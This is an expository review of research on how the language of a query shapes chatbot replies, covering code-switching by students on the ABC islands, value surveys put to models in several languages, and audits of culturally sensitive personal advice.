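Forty-two students from the islands' two universities each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. The first was about their studies and careers, and the second about local food, traditions and everyday customs. The chatbot always opened in English. The students knew they could answer in any language and switch at any time, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to reply in the language of the latest message. Eighteen students used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24 used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, depending on which model was available in their session.

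Bush and colleagues counted a switch whenever a student's message had a different main language from the one before. Many students switched, but not often. In the first conversation, 28 percent of the GPT group and 54 percent of the Llama group switched at least once; in the second, 67 and 42 percent did. Only 13 of the students' 479 messages mixed languages, and 12 of those paired English with another language.

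English was the most common language in both conversations. As the researchers had expected, the share of Papiamentu and Spanish in the sample as a whole rose when the topic turned to local culture. The table shows the average share of each student's messages. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in Papiamentu and Spanish, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Group | Dutch or English: university → culture | Papiamentu or Spanish: university → culture | Corrected *p* |
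|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 students | 78% → 67% | 15% → 24% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 (18 students) | 92% → 72% | 3% → 22% | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (24 students) | 68% → 64% | 24% → 25% | 1.00 |

The increase came almost entirely from the students who used GPT-5.5. This does not show that GPT-5.5 encouraged them to use their local languages, because the students in the two groups may have differed to begin with. Everyone also discussed university life first, so some students may have used more Papiamentu in the second conversation because they had learned by then that the chatbot would answer in it.

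Twenty international medical students in Curaçao, who all used GPT-5.5, served as a comparison group. They study entirely in English, and 99 percent of their messages about university were in English. In the conversation about culture, the share fell to 87 percent. The other languages they used included Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. Thirteen of the 20 used another language at least once in that conversation, compared with two in the conversation about university. The shift with topic is therefore not limited to people from the islands, although these students also had the conversation about university first.

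Between 89 and 97 percent of the students' language switches came just after the chatbot had asked a new question. But Bush and colleagues had told the chatbot to end every turn with a question, so nearly all messages followed one, whether or not the student switched. The result therefore doesn't show that new questions prompt people to change language, and the researchers themselves warn against making much of it.

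The sample was small, and 22 of the 64 people who began the first conversation did not complete the study. Students may also write differently in a five-minute experiment with a chatbot than when they have a real problem to solve.

### Reasons for choosing a language

It helps to know why a user wrote in English before inferring her preferences from it. Among the students in Curaçao and Aruba, 83 percent said they preferred Papiamentu with friends, 60 percent preferred Dutch at university, and 67 percent preferred English with AI. English was not the top choice in any other setting. Their use of English with AI is therefore better evidence of how they use chatbots than of their lives with family or friends.

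Habit may be one reason multilingual people write to chatbots in English. Sociolinguists call the language that people expect in a given situation the unmarked choice, because using it conveys nothing special. If English has become the unmarked choice for chatbots, a student may write in it without considering the alternatives, much as she would fill in a Dutch tax form in Dutch.

Students may also choose a language in response to the system. The English greeting probably encouraged answers in English, and Bush and colleagues cite work by Parekh and colleagues (2020) in which users adapted to the way a chatbot mixed languages. They also cite Choi, Lee and Lee (2023), who found that multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a conversational system to handle, and changed how they wrote after it had failed to understand them. Such expectations can be reasonable, since tests of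 older models found better results for prompts in English than for the same tasks in Bangla, Hindi or Urdu.

People tend to reuse the phrasing of whoever they are talking to. Knoeferle and colleagues describe a finding that people did this more with a computer they believed to be simple than with one they believed to be advanced, regardless of the computer's real abilities. A user's choice of language may likewise reflect an outdated idea of what chatbots can do.

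In Bush and colleagues' data, students who rated themselves more familiar with AI switched languages less often. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with about 1.3 fewer switches over the two conversations. Experienced users may have learned that English works best, or they may have settled into a routine. The analysis covered only 35 students and cannot distinguish these explanations. Discomfort does not seem to be the main explanation, since the students did not report feeling less at ease switching languages with a chatbot than with a person. This evidence is weak, though, because their answers to the two questions about it were inconsistent.

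In another study that Bush and colleagues cite, Wang and Komlodi found that some multilingual people deliberately switched languages when searching for information, either to get translations or to reach specialist material. Such a choice indicates which sources a person wants to reach and may have little to do with where she comes from. A user in Germany might ask about a medicine in English because she hopes for an answer based on international research, even though she lives under German prescription rules and has no connection with the United States.

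One student in Curaçao or Aruba wrote to a chatbot in Papiamentu about hot dogs and cheese pastries, and it replied in Spanish. The student then made an unusually clear request, in English: "Speak Papiamentu!" A system that took the language of the latest message as a sign of what the user wanted would have answered in English, contrary to that request.

These reasons also make it harder to infer a person's background with Bayes' rule. The share of people with a certain background who write in a given language varies with the topic, the chatbot's language and what users have learned to expect from the chatbot. A system that looked for Papiamentu or Spanish to recognise students from the islands would have missed about 85 percent of the average student's messages about university and 76 percent of those about food and traditions.

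## Value questionnaires given to models in different languages

Most experiments on query language and values give a model a questionnaire written for people, in two or more languages. The questions usually come from the World Values Survey or from the 24-item questionnaire for Hofstede's national scales. Researchers compare the model's answers across languages and with those of human respondents.

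### How a survey becomes a test of a model

Researchers need the same questions in each language, and the World Values Survey supplies many translations. Its questionnaire is translated into every language that at least 15 percent of a country's population speak as their first language, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers then rewrite each question as a prompt and add an instruction on the form of the reply. In one prompt, the preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asks the model how important moderation is on a scale of 1 to 5, requires it to reply "my answer is X", and asks it not to repeat that it is an AI without preferences.

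Researchers ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. They repeat each question many times because models normally pick their words partly at random and may answer 3 one time and 4 the next. They treat the average as the model's answer in that language.

Researchers can then calculate the shift, which is the difference between the model's average answers in two languages, and the alignment, which is how close its answers are to those of people in a particular country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese respondents average 3 on a ten-point question and Americans average 6. A model that answers 6.5 in English and 5.5 in Chinese has shifted in the right direction, by a third of the human difference, but its Chinese answer is still much closer to the American average. Another model might answer 6 in English and 9 in Chinese, a shift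 as large as the human difference but in the wrong direction. A large shift is therefore not evidence that a model represents Chinese speakers well.

### An early test with Egyptian and American respondents

In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method on their assumption that a language can stand for its dominant culture, with Arabic for Egypt and English for the United States. They took 303 Egyptian participants in the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described one of these people to the model, then had it answer 30 survey questions as that person. For questions with ordered options, the score was

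score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

A model that was three points off on a ten-point question would score 0.67. AlKhamissi and colleagues left out any question that both members of a matched pair had answered identically, because it could not help distinguish the two countries. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Model | Match with Egyptians: English → Arabic prompt | Match with Americans: Arabic → English prompt |
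|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 → 50.2 | 63.8 → 66.0 |
| AceGPT-Chat (adapted to Arabic) | 46.2 → 49.5 | 51.1 → 54.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (trained mostly on English) | 48.0 → 44.7 | 62.3 → 63.9 |
| mT0-XXL (more balanced mix of languages) | 45.2 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 53.2 |

The country's own language gave the better match in six of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 3.5 points. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched Americans almost 14 points better than Egyptians, a gap more than four times its gain from switching to Arabic. LLaMA-2-Chat matched Egyptians less well in Arabic, probably because its training data included too little Arabic text for it to handle the questions properly.

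The descriptions also named the person's region, such as Cairo. The experiment therefore measured the effect of using Arabic when the description already places the person in Egypt. A chatbot that receives an Arabic question from a stranger has no such description, and its assumptions based on the language alone could be quite different.

### GPT and ERNIE in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang tested the effect of language alone in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to a version of GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 100 answers per language for each test, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

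Some of the tests measured social orientation, or how far a person puts the group before the self. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an item listed in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. Other tests measured cognitive style. Analytic thinking concentrates on the object itself and on formal logic, while holistic thinking gives more weight to context. Earlier research had found Americans more independent and analytic on average, and Chinese people more interdependent and holistic. Both models showed the same pattern, with more interdependent and holistic responses in Chinese than in English.

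| Task | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Choose overlapping circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues | More overlap | Less overlap |
| Explain why someone behaved as they did | More weight on the situation | More weight on personality |
| Judge a logically valid argument with an implausible conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy | More likely to reject it | More likely to accept it |
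| Estimate whether two fighting kindergarteners might become lovers as adults | Higher probability | Lower probability |

In Chinese, the models also more often gave a range of scores or replied that the answer depended on the circumstances.

Zhang and Lu told PsyPost that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Such labels normally refer to a standardised difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues used the same measure for moral dilemmas. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. With 100 answers from one model, it reflects only how much the model's answers vary between repeats, which may be very little. If a model averaged 5.0 in English and 5.2 in Chinese with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standardised difference would be 0.8, which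 psychologists call large. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.25, the same 0.2-point difference would give 0.16, which is small. The label shows that the language effect stood out from the models' randomness, but not that it was as large as a cultural difference between people.

The advertising test was closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked the model for advice on slogans for products such as insurance. The slogans included "Your future, your peace of mind" and one beginning "Your family's future, your promise". MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that the model was more likely to recommend the family slogan in Chinese than in English. This advice could easily be wrong for the advertiser, for example if a Chinese-speaking insurance agent in Hamburg asks in Chinese about a campaign aimed at German customers.

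Lu, Song and Zhang also told the models, in English, to answer as an average person born and living in China. The models' English answers then became about as interdependent and holistic as their Chinese ones. But this instruction gave the models a role to play. A user who writes "I am from China" is giving information about herself and may not want the chatbot to answer as if it were Chinese too.

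Zhang sees a risk for people in Singapore and Malaysia who use chatbots in English, since much English training text comes from more individualist countries. These users would get the pattern of answers that models give in English, although their own societies are comparatively collectivist.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared a newer ERNIE model, ERNIE 4.5, with GPT-4o to see whether a model's country of origin determines its cultural style. When people sort objects, East Asians tend to group those that have a relationship with each other. The Chinese model showed the opposite tendency, so whether a model looks Chinese can depend on the psychological test used.

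### Prompt language against an explicit perspective

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in the published version of *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared the effect of the language directly with that of a stated culture. They put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models in 11 languages, and paired each language with one country, such as Turkish with Turkey. Every question had four versions:

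- in the local language, with no perspective;
- in the local language, from the perspective of "a human";
- in the local language, from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person;
- in English, from the perspective of a Turkish person.

Each prompt ran 12 times, which makes

63 questions × 11 languages or cultures × 4 versions × 12 repeats × 10 models = 332,640 answers.

Both the language and the stated perspective changed the answers, but the stated perspective brought them closer to those of people in the country than the language did. Using both worked no better than stating the perspective in English. This is consistent with the assumption behind the simple calculation of values from language, that language adds no information once the country is known. It suggests that a reliable statement of the user's country is more useful to a developer than any inference from the user's language,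 at least where national averages are a sensible target.

Neither method overcame the models' shared default. All ten, including those from Chinese companies, gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Their answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The woman in Germany who writes in Chinese might therefore get answers that suit Germany reasonably well, but only because the default happens to be near the German average, which would not help a Chinese speaker in Cairo.

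The ten models date from 2024 or earlier. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* repeats part of the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of language and country. Its prompts gave no cue except the language, named the user's country, gave the model a national role, or asked how people in the country would answer. Naming a country often changed the answers substantially, but still did not always bring them closer to those of people who live there.

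### One multilingual speaker or many monolingual ones

Some researchers treat any shift in a model's answers between languages as a fault. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) starts from the premise that a person who speaks several languages will answer translations of the same question similarly. The experiments on cultural frame switching show that this is only roughly true of bicultural people, but the premise gives a clear standard for testing a model.

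*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tests whether a model behaves like a polyglot, who has one set of opinions and can express it in any language, or like a multitude of monolingual speakers, each with their own opinions. The study uses 24 questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already put into English, Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

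Models sometimes change their answer when the options are reordered, so Labat and colleagues tried all 120 orders of the five options. They also labelled the options with either letters or numbers and ended the prompt in three different ways. Across eight languages, this made 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 versions of each question.

Most of the more than 30 models gave answers too inconsistent to count as a stable opinion in any language. Only seven gave their most common answer to more than 40 percent of the versions of a question, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59 percent.

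For these seven models, Labat and colleagues measured how much the language explained. They grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, and calculated the entropy *H*, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are:

H = −(sum over the three answers of p × log₂ p)

It is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1.585 bits if all three are equally common. The mutual information between answer and language is the amount by which the entropy falls once the language is known:

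information from language = H(answer) − H(answer | language)

Language accounted for 0.19 of the 0.84 bits of average entropy for Llama 3.1 70B (roughly a fifth), and for 0.28 of 0.86 bits for Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model (about a third). In all seven models, language mattered more than the order of the options, after an adjustment for there being far more orders than languages. Most of the entropy still came from sources other than language.

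The averages hide large differences between questions. The last two columns of the table show the number of languages in which each model mostly agreed, was neutral or disagreed.

| Statement | Information from language, average of seven models (bits) | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.56 | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Children have a duty to care for ill parents | 0.43 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
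| Work comes before spare time | 0.39 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 0.15 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Taxes should go towards preventing pollution | 0.14 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Employers should prefer men to women | 0.12 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |

On discrimination and the environment, the models gave consistent answers across languages and even agreed with one another. On work and family duty, their answers varied more with the language. Labat and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to avoid harmful statements. Such training would cover sexism in any language but would barely address whether work should come before leisure. They say it is also possible that this training carries over only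 partly from one language to another.

The questions on which the models' answers differed are similar to those people ask chatbots, such as questions about a career or an ageing parent. Fischer and Schwartz also found real differences between countries on obligations towards others. But Labat and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with those of human respondents, so their results do not show whether differences between a model's Czech and French answers match differences between Czech and French people.

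### Good language skills and poorly matched values

If models learned national values along with a language, their answers should move closer to local opinion as they got better at the language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with Google's Gemma models and three generations of OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are favourable cases for treating language as a proxy for culture, because most speakers of each live in one country.

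Rystrøm and colleagues had the model imagine a survey of ten random people on a topic and write their replies, instead of asking for its own opinion. The prompt never named a country. A second model counted how many of the imaginary people were in favour. They then correlated these shares with the shares of real respondents in favour of the same topics.

The Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved. The OpenAI models did so only in English; their trend was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch their match became worse. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion when they answered in Dutch, and three were closer to American than to Danish opinion when they answered in Danish. None showed this American bias in Portuguese.

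Even the best scores were only about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most pairs of countries in the survey correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. The two kinds of correlation differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that an American opinion poll would be a better guide to Danish opinion than a model prompted in Danish.

Some of the poor match was noise. A model's consistency, meaning how similar its answers were when Rystrøm and colleagues repeated the questions, predicted its match with human opinion better than its language skills did. Inconsistent answers limit how high a correlation can be:

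highest expected correlation ≈ √(consistency of the model × consistency of the survey)

With illustrative figures of 0.4 for the model and 0.75 for the survey, the limit is about 0.55, even if the model's underlying opinions match the population's perfectly. Asking each question repeatedly and averaging the answers would help to distinguish a model with the wrong values from one with no stable values.

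Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) had already tested older models in 13 languages, each spoken mostly in one country. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' answers differed significantly between languages, but these differences did not match those between countries in human surveys.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, question whether there is much of a shift. They collected 281 statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and used a panel of models to score what agreeing with each one implies on Hofstede's scales. Agreeing with the internship statement, for instance, indicates a low tolerance of unequal power. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 then considered arguments for and against each statement, in English and in Chinese, and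 gave a verdict.

On most scales, changing the language made no significant difference. The main exceptions were GPT-4.1 on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek-R1 on power distance and long-term orientation. GPT-4.1's answers were more long-term in Chinese, which matches Hofstede's national scores. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more egalitarian in Chinese, although Hofstede's scores show greater acceptance of hierarchy in China than in the United States.

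Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the country of their developers and adapt little to their users. Their evidence is weaker for the first claim than for the second. When they compared the models with human scores, they used the American models' answers in English and the Chinese models' answers in Chinese, and counted only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. This selection exaggerates the contrast. When they included all the relevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 looked more American than Chinese on several scales.

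### Why the studies disagree

A comparison of the methods makes the conflicting results less surprising.

| Study | Languages | Questions | How the model answered | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | English, Arabic | 30 from the World Values Survey | Chose an option as a described person | Matched individuals in two countries |
| Lu, Song and Zhang | English, Chinese | Psychological scales and reasoning tasks | Gave ratings and choices | Patterns known from earlier research |
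| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté | 11 languages | 63 from two value surveys | Gave a number | National averages |
| Labat and colleagues | 8 European languages | 24 from the European Values Study | Most probable option | None |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | English, Danish, Dutch, Portuguese | Topics from two value surveys | Wrote replies for ten imaginary people | Share of the population in favour |
| Negru and colleagues | English, Chinese | 281 debate statements | Weighed arguments, then gave a verdict | Hofstede's national scores |

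Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the same model can show both the shift that Lu, Song and Zhang found and the poor match with national opinion that Rystrøm and colleagues found.

The results of Lu, Song and Zhang do conflict with those of Negru and colleagues, since both studies looked for a shift between English and Chinese. The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. A question about circles that represent a family may draw on quite different parts of the training text than a debate about unpaid internships, and Labat and colleagues found that one model can be steady on some topics and divided on others. Negru and colleagues also had few statements for some scales, only 24 for long-term orientation, so moderate shifts might not have reached significance. Lu, Song and Zhang repeated the same test 100 times, which makes even a small shift easy to detect.

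In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) found that models gave different answers in Chinese and English, but also that a model's size affected its values more than its family, such as Llama or Mixtral, did. A result for one version of GPT-4 may not apply to the next.

Translation alone can make a model's answers differ between languages. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that where the English version of a question refers to "casual sex", the German version refers to frequently changing partners and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. A model with the same opinions in all three languages could reasonably give three different answers. Negru and colleagues used Google Translate to translate their prompts into Chinese, and no Chinese speaker checked the result.

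Translation does not explain every shift, though. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, using first the official translations and then new ones from DeepL, a machine translation service. The shifts under the two sets of translations correlated at 0.94 or higher, so the exact wording can't have mattered much. The result might be different for Chinese or Arabic, which are less similar to English than Spanish and French are.

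The form of the answer also affects the result. A model that must pick a number cannot object to the question or say that the answer depends on the family. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) shows that a model's measured alignment varies with how strictly the prompt limits its reply. Labat and colleagues recorded the most probable option without having the model write an answer, and they cite evidence that this option sometimes differs from a model's free-text answer. Negru and colleagues instead asked for arguments on both sides first, which may have reduced differences that an immediate answer would have shown.

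Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same answers, depending on how they measure the distance between model and human answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between two common measures of this distance. It recommends using several measures and dozens of samples for each question.

### From the questionnaire to the person who asks

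People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of family from 1 to 5. The nurse in Vienna might ask whether to move back to Izmir to look after her mother, and the reply could run to several paragraphs. A model that rates family duty higher in Turkish may or may not give her different advice. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which compared GPT models with national survey data, urges caution in generalising from survey answers to other uses. The slogan test of Lu, Song and Zhang shows that a shift in answers between languages can extend to a recommendation, but choosing between two slogans is very different from a conversation about a parent.

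A model can also match a country's average on every question without resembling anyone who lives there. People's opinions on different questions tend to be correlated. Someone who is strict about religion, for example, is often strict about divorce. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* tests whether models' answers are correlated in the same way, and finds that high average agreement with human data does not guarantee that they are. A chatbot that combined the religious views of one half of the population with the family views of the other could score well and still give advice that seems odd to both halves.

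Using countries as the benchmark is a further problem because most variation in values lies within them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with individuals of different social backgrounds in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. It also asks whether surveys can compare values accurately between cultures. If Japanese and Dutch respondents use a five-point scale differently, a model could match both averages and still misrepresent how the two groups' values differ.

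Researchers also tend to choose languages spoken mostly in one country, because these give the clearest benchmark. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté paired languages and countries by their number of native speakers, and *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) avoided languages such as Spanish that many countries share. This choice makes sense, but it leaves out the cases in which language is the least reliable guide to a user's cultural background. To find out whether a model's shift suits the nurse, researchers would have to ask both the model and people like her the same questions in Turkish and German.

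## Requests for personal advice: the effect of language and of a stated country

Jeripity Venkata measured advice directly by giving models personal dilemmas instead of survey questions, and varied both the language of the request and whether the user named a country.

### Ten dilemmas in four versions

The audit covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of its ten dilemmas, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job, but she does not want to. Others concern an arranged marriage, a degree chosen by the user's parents, a mistaken decision by a manager, and an eldest child with ageing parents and a job offer abroad. Every request ends with "What should I do?"

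The users supposedly came from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. The paper's abstract counts seven languages, but its results cover nine, including English. Each request could take four forms:

| | No country stated | Country stated ("I am from India") |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Version 1 | Version 4 |
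| **User's own language** | Version 2 | Version 3 |

Version 1 has the same wording for everyone, so Jeripity Venkata ran it only once for each dilemma and model and counted it as the American case. He ran the other three versions for each of the remaining nine countries, which makes

10 dilemmas × 3 models × (1 + 9 countries × 3 versions) = 840 answers.

Suppose a model gives different advice in Hindi and in English when nobody has named a country. It may have inferred from the Hindi that the user is Indian, or it may simply write differently in Hindi. If both requests include "I am from India", the model knows the country either way, and only the language differs:

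effect of language = score(own language, country stated) − score(English, country stated)

This comparison measures the effect of a query's language, excluding any effect that comes from inferring the user's country from it. That inference may account for most of the effect when someone asks a question in Hindi without stating a country.

### How far the advice moved

Each score averages the ratings of the audit's two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, on the five-point scale where 5 is the most individualist. With the country stated, Claude's advice was 0.144 points more collectivist in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice was also more individualist in the user's own language, by 0.094 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

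These shifts are small. Claude's average fell about as much as it would if one answer in seven dropped by a full point. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4. A common correction for running three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167, which Claude's result narrowly misses and Gemini's clearly misses. GPT-5.4's shift is so close to Gemini's that the audit gives little reason to call only Gemini sensitive to language.

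The contrast between Claude and Gemini is more informative than either figure alone, because poor translations, or judges that read Hindi differently from English, would tend to push all the models in the same direction.

Stating a country had a larger effect than changing the language. The table gives average scores across the three models. English requests that named no country averaged 4.23.

| Country and language | Own language, no country stated | Own language, country stated | English, country stated |
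|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China (Chinese) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia (Russian) | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
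| Average | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Naming a country in an English request lowered the average from 4.23 to 3.71. Writing in one of the eight other languages without naming a country lowered it to 3.91. Once the country was stated, language made almost no difference to the average. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found something similar with questionnaires: the local language had no further effect once a national perspective was stated.

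The effect of stating a country depended heavily on which one it was. In English queries, "I am from India" made the advice 1.18 points more collectivist, whereas "I am from Germany" made it 0.17 points more individualist. Asking in Hindi without naming a country had nearly as strong an effect as naming India in English. Asking in Japanese moved the advice by only 0.33 points, less than half the effect of naming Japan, even though Japanese indicates Japan at least as clearly as Hindi indicates India.

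With no country stated, Gemini also gave more collectivist advice in the users' own languages than in English, and the difference was larger than in the other two models. Its advice was more individualist in those languages than in English only when both requests named the country. Perhaps "I am from India" is a stronger cue in English, where the user could be from anywhere, than in Hindi, where it adds little. The audit did not test this explanation.

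A country label is also ambiguous for diaspora users. A woman from Pune who has lived in Hamburg for 20 years can truthfully write "I am from India". If the models responded as they did in the audit, this sentence would make their advice noticeably more collectivist, even though she had said nothing about her own views.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The two judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.575), so each judge's scores account for about a third of the variance in the other's (0.575² ≈ 0.33). Averaging the scores reduces the noise from random disagreement, which would mostly hide small effects. A preference shared by both judges would be a more serious problem because averaging cannot remove it, and no human scored a sample of the answers as a check.

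The scoring prompt also told the judges which country the user came from. They might have rated the same paragraph as more collectivist when they believed an Indian user would read it. Nigeria provides a check on this because the audit treats English as Nigeria's own language. With no country stated, the models received the same requests for Nigeria as for the United States, and only the judges were told different countries. The averages were 4.17 and 4.23, so the information made little difference here. It might have mattered more for a country about which the judges have stronger stereotypes.

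The comparison with unlabelled English is also weak because it rests on ten answers per model, one for each dilemma. For Claude, the label's effect in that comparison could plausibly be zero. Comparing the first two columns of the table gives a better estimate because it holds the language constant. In that comparison, naming the country lowered the average score by 0.20 points, though it raised the score slightly for Brazil and Germany.

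### The comparison with local values

The audit's main claim is that the models were more individualist than people in the users' countries, by an average of 0.76 points on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the models were less individualist than the people, by 0.43 points.

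These gaps depend on the survey questions used to represent local values, and most of those questions appear to be the wrong ones. The audit identifies its five questions by their numbers in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, but four of those numbers belong to other topics in the question list published with the survey's Japanese data (World Values Survey, 2023).

| Number | Dilemmas compared with it | Topic according to the audit | Topic in the survey |
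|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Woman's career after marriage | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Eldest child abroad, crime by a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
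| Q6 | Therapy, religious event | Religion | Importance of religion in life |

The national scores suggest that the audit used data from the wrong survey questions, rather than just mislabelling the right ones. On the supposed divorce question, Germany scores 2.35 and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly less accepting of divorce than Indians. On the supposed authority question, China and Mexico are at opposite ends of the scale, which is plausible for trust in government but not for questioning a doctor. The audit also seems to have compared advice about a woman's career with her country's confidence in its universities. The survey has much more suitable questions, including whether divorce is justifiable (Q185) and whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (Q38).

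The claim that the models stereotyped Japanese users loses most of its support as a result. Japan has the maximum score of 5.00 on two of the five questions, which the audit used for four of the ten dilemmas. Advice cannot score above 5, the most individualist value, so on those dilemmas the gap could only be zero or negative. One of the two questions is about respect for authority. In the World Values Survey (2023) data for Japan, 1,091 of the 1,353 respondents said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, 226 did not mind and 25 thought it good. These answers average about 4.6 on the audit's scale, whereas an average of 5.00 would require everyone to have said it would be a bad thing. The audit may have scaled the scores to the highest and lowest countries rather than to the answer options, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

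The audit's worked example of a woman's career in India also contains a mistake. It uses 2.08 as the Indian benchmark, but that is India's average over all five questions. The audit's table gives 1.00 for the question in the example, so an answer that scores 3.9 would be 2.9 points above the benchmark, not 1.82.

Jeripity Venkata checked his choice of questions by having GPT-4o match the dilemmas to the same five topics, and its matches mostly agreed with his. This tested whether divorce is a sensible topic for a dilemma about an unhappy marriage, so it could not reveal that Q45 is about something else. He published his data and code, so someone else could recalculate the gaps with better questions. The error does not change the effects of language and of the label, because they compare two answers for the same country and the benchmark cancels out.

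The finding about the average level of the advice also holds. Across all 840 answers, the average was about 3.8, clearly on the individualist side of the midpoint. Adding the benchmarks back to the reported gaps gives topic averages of about 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for the manager, so the models supported independence in private life and were close to neutral on work.

Even with suitable survey questions, it would be hard to say that 3.8 is too individualist. Jeripity Venkata intended the dilemmas to be balanced, but in most of them the user has already taken a side. The newly married woman says she doesn't want to give up her career, and another user, whose family considers therapy shameful, writes "I feel I genuinely need help." A sympathetic aunt in Lagos might encourage them too. A national average is also not a very good standard for these two people, because they disagree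 with their families, and their own words are better evidence of their values than their compatriots' opinions.

### Everyday requests in six languages

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests modelled on real English queries in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The requests included a plan for better sleep, tips for a research paper and ways for a 13-year-old to earn money at home. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew.

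They tested five small or medium-sized models: Qwen3-14B from China, Magistral from France, Sarvam-m from India, and two sizes of the Canadian model Aya. Each model answered each of the 20 requests ten times in each of the six languages, for a total of 6,000 answers. Another model, Command A, scored the answers for completeness, language, factual correctness, practical usefulness and risk.

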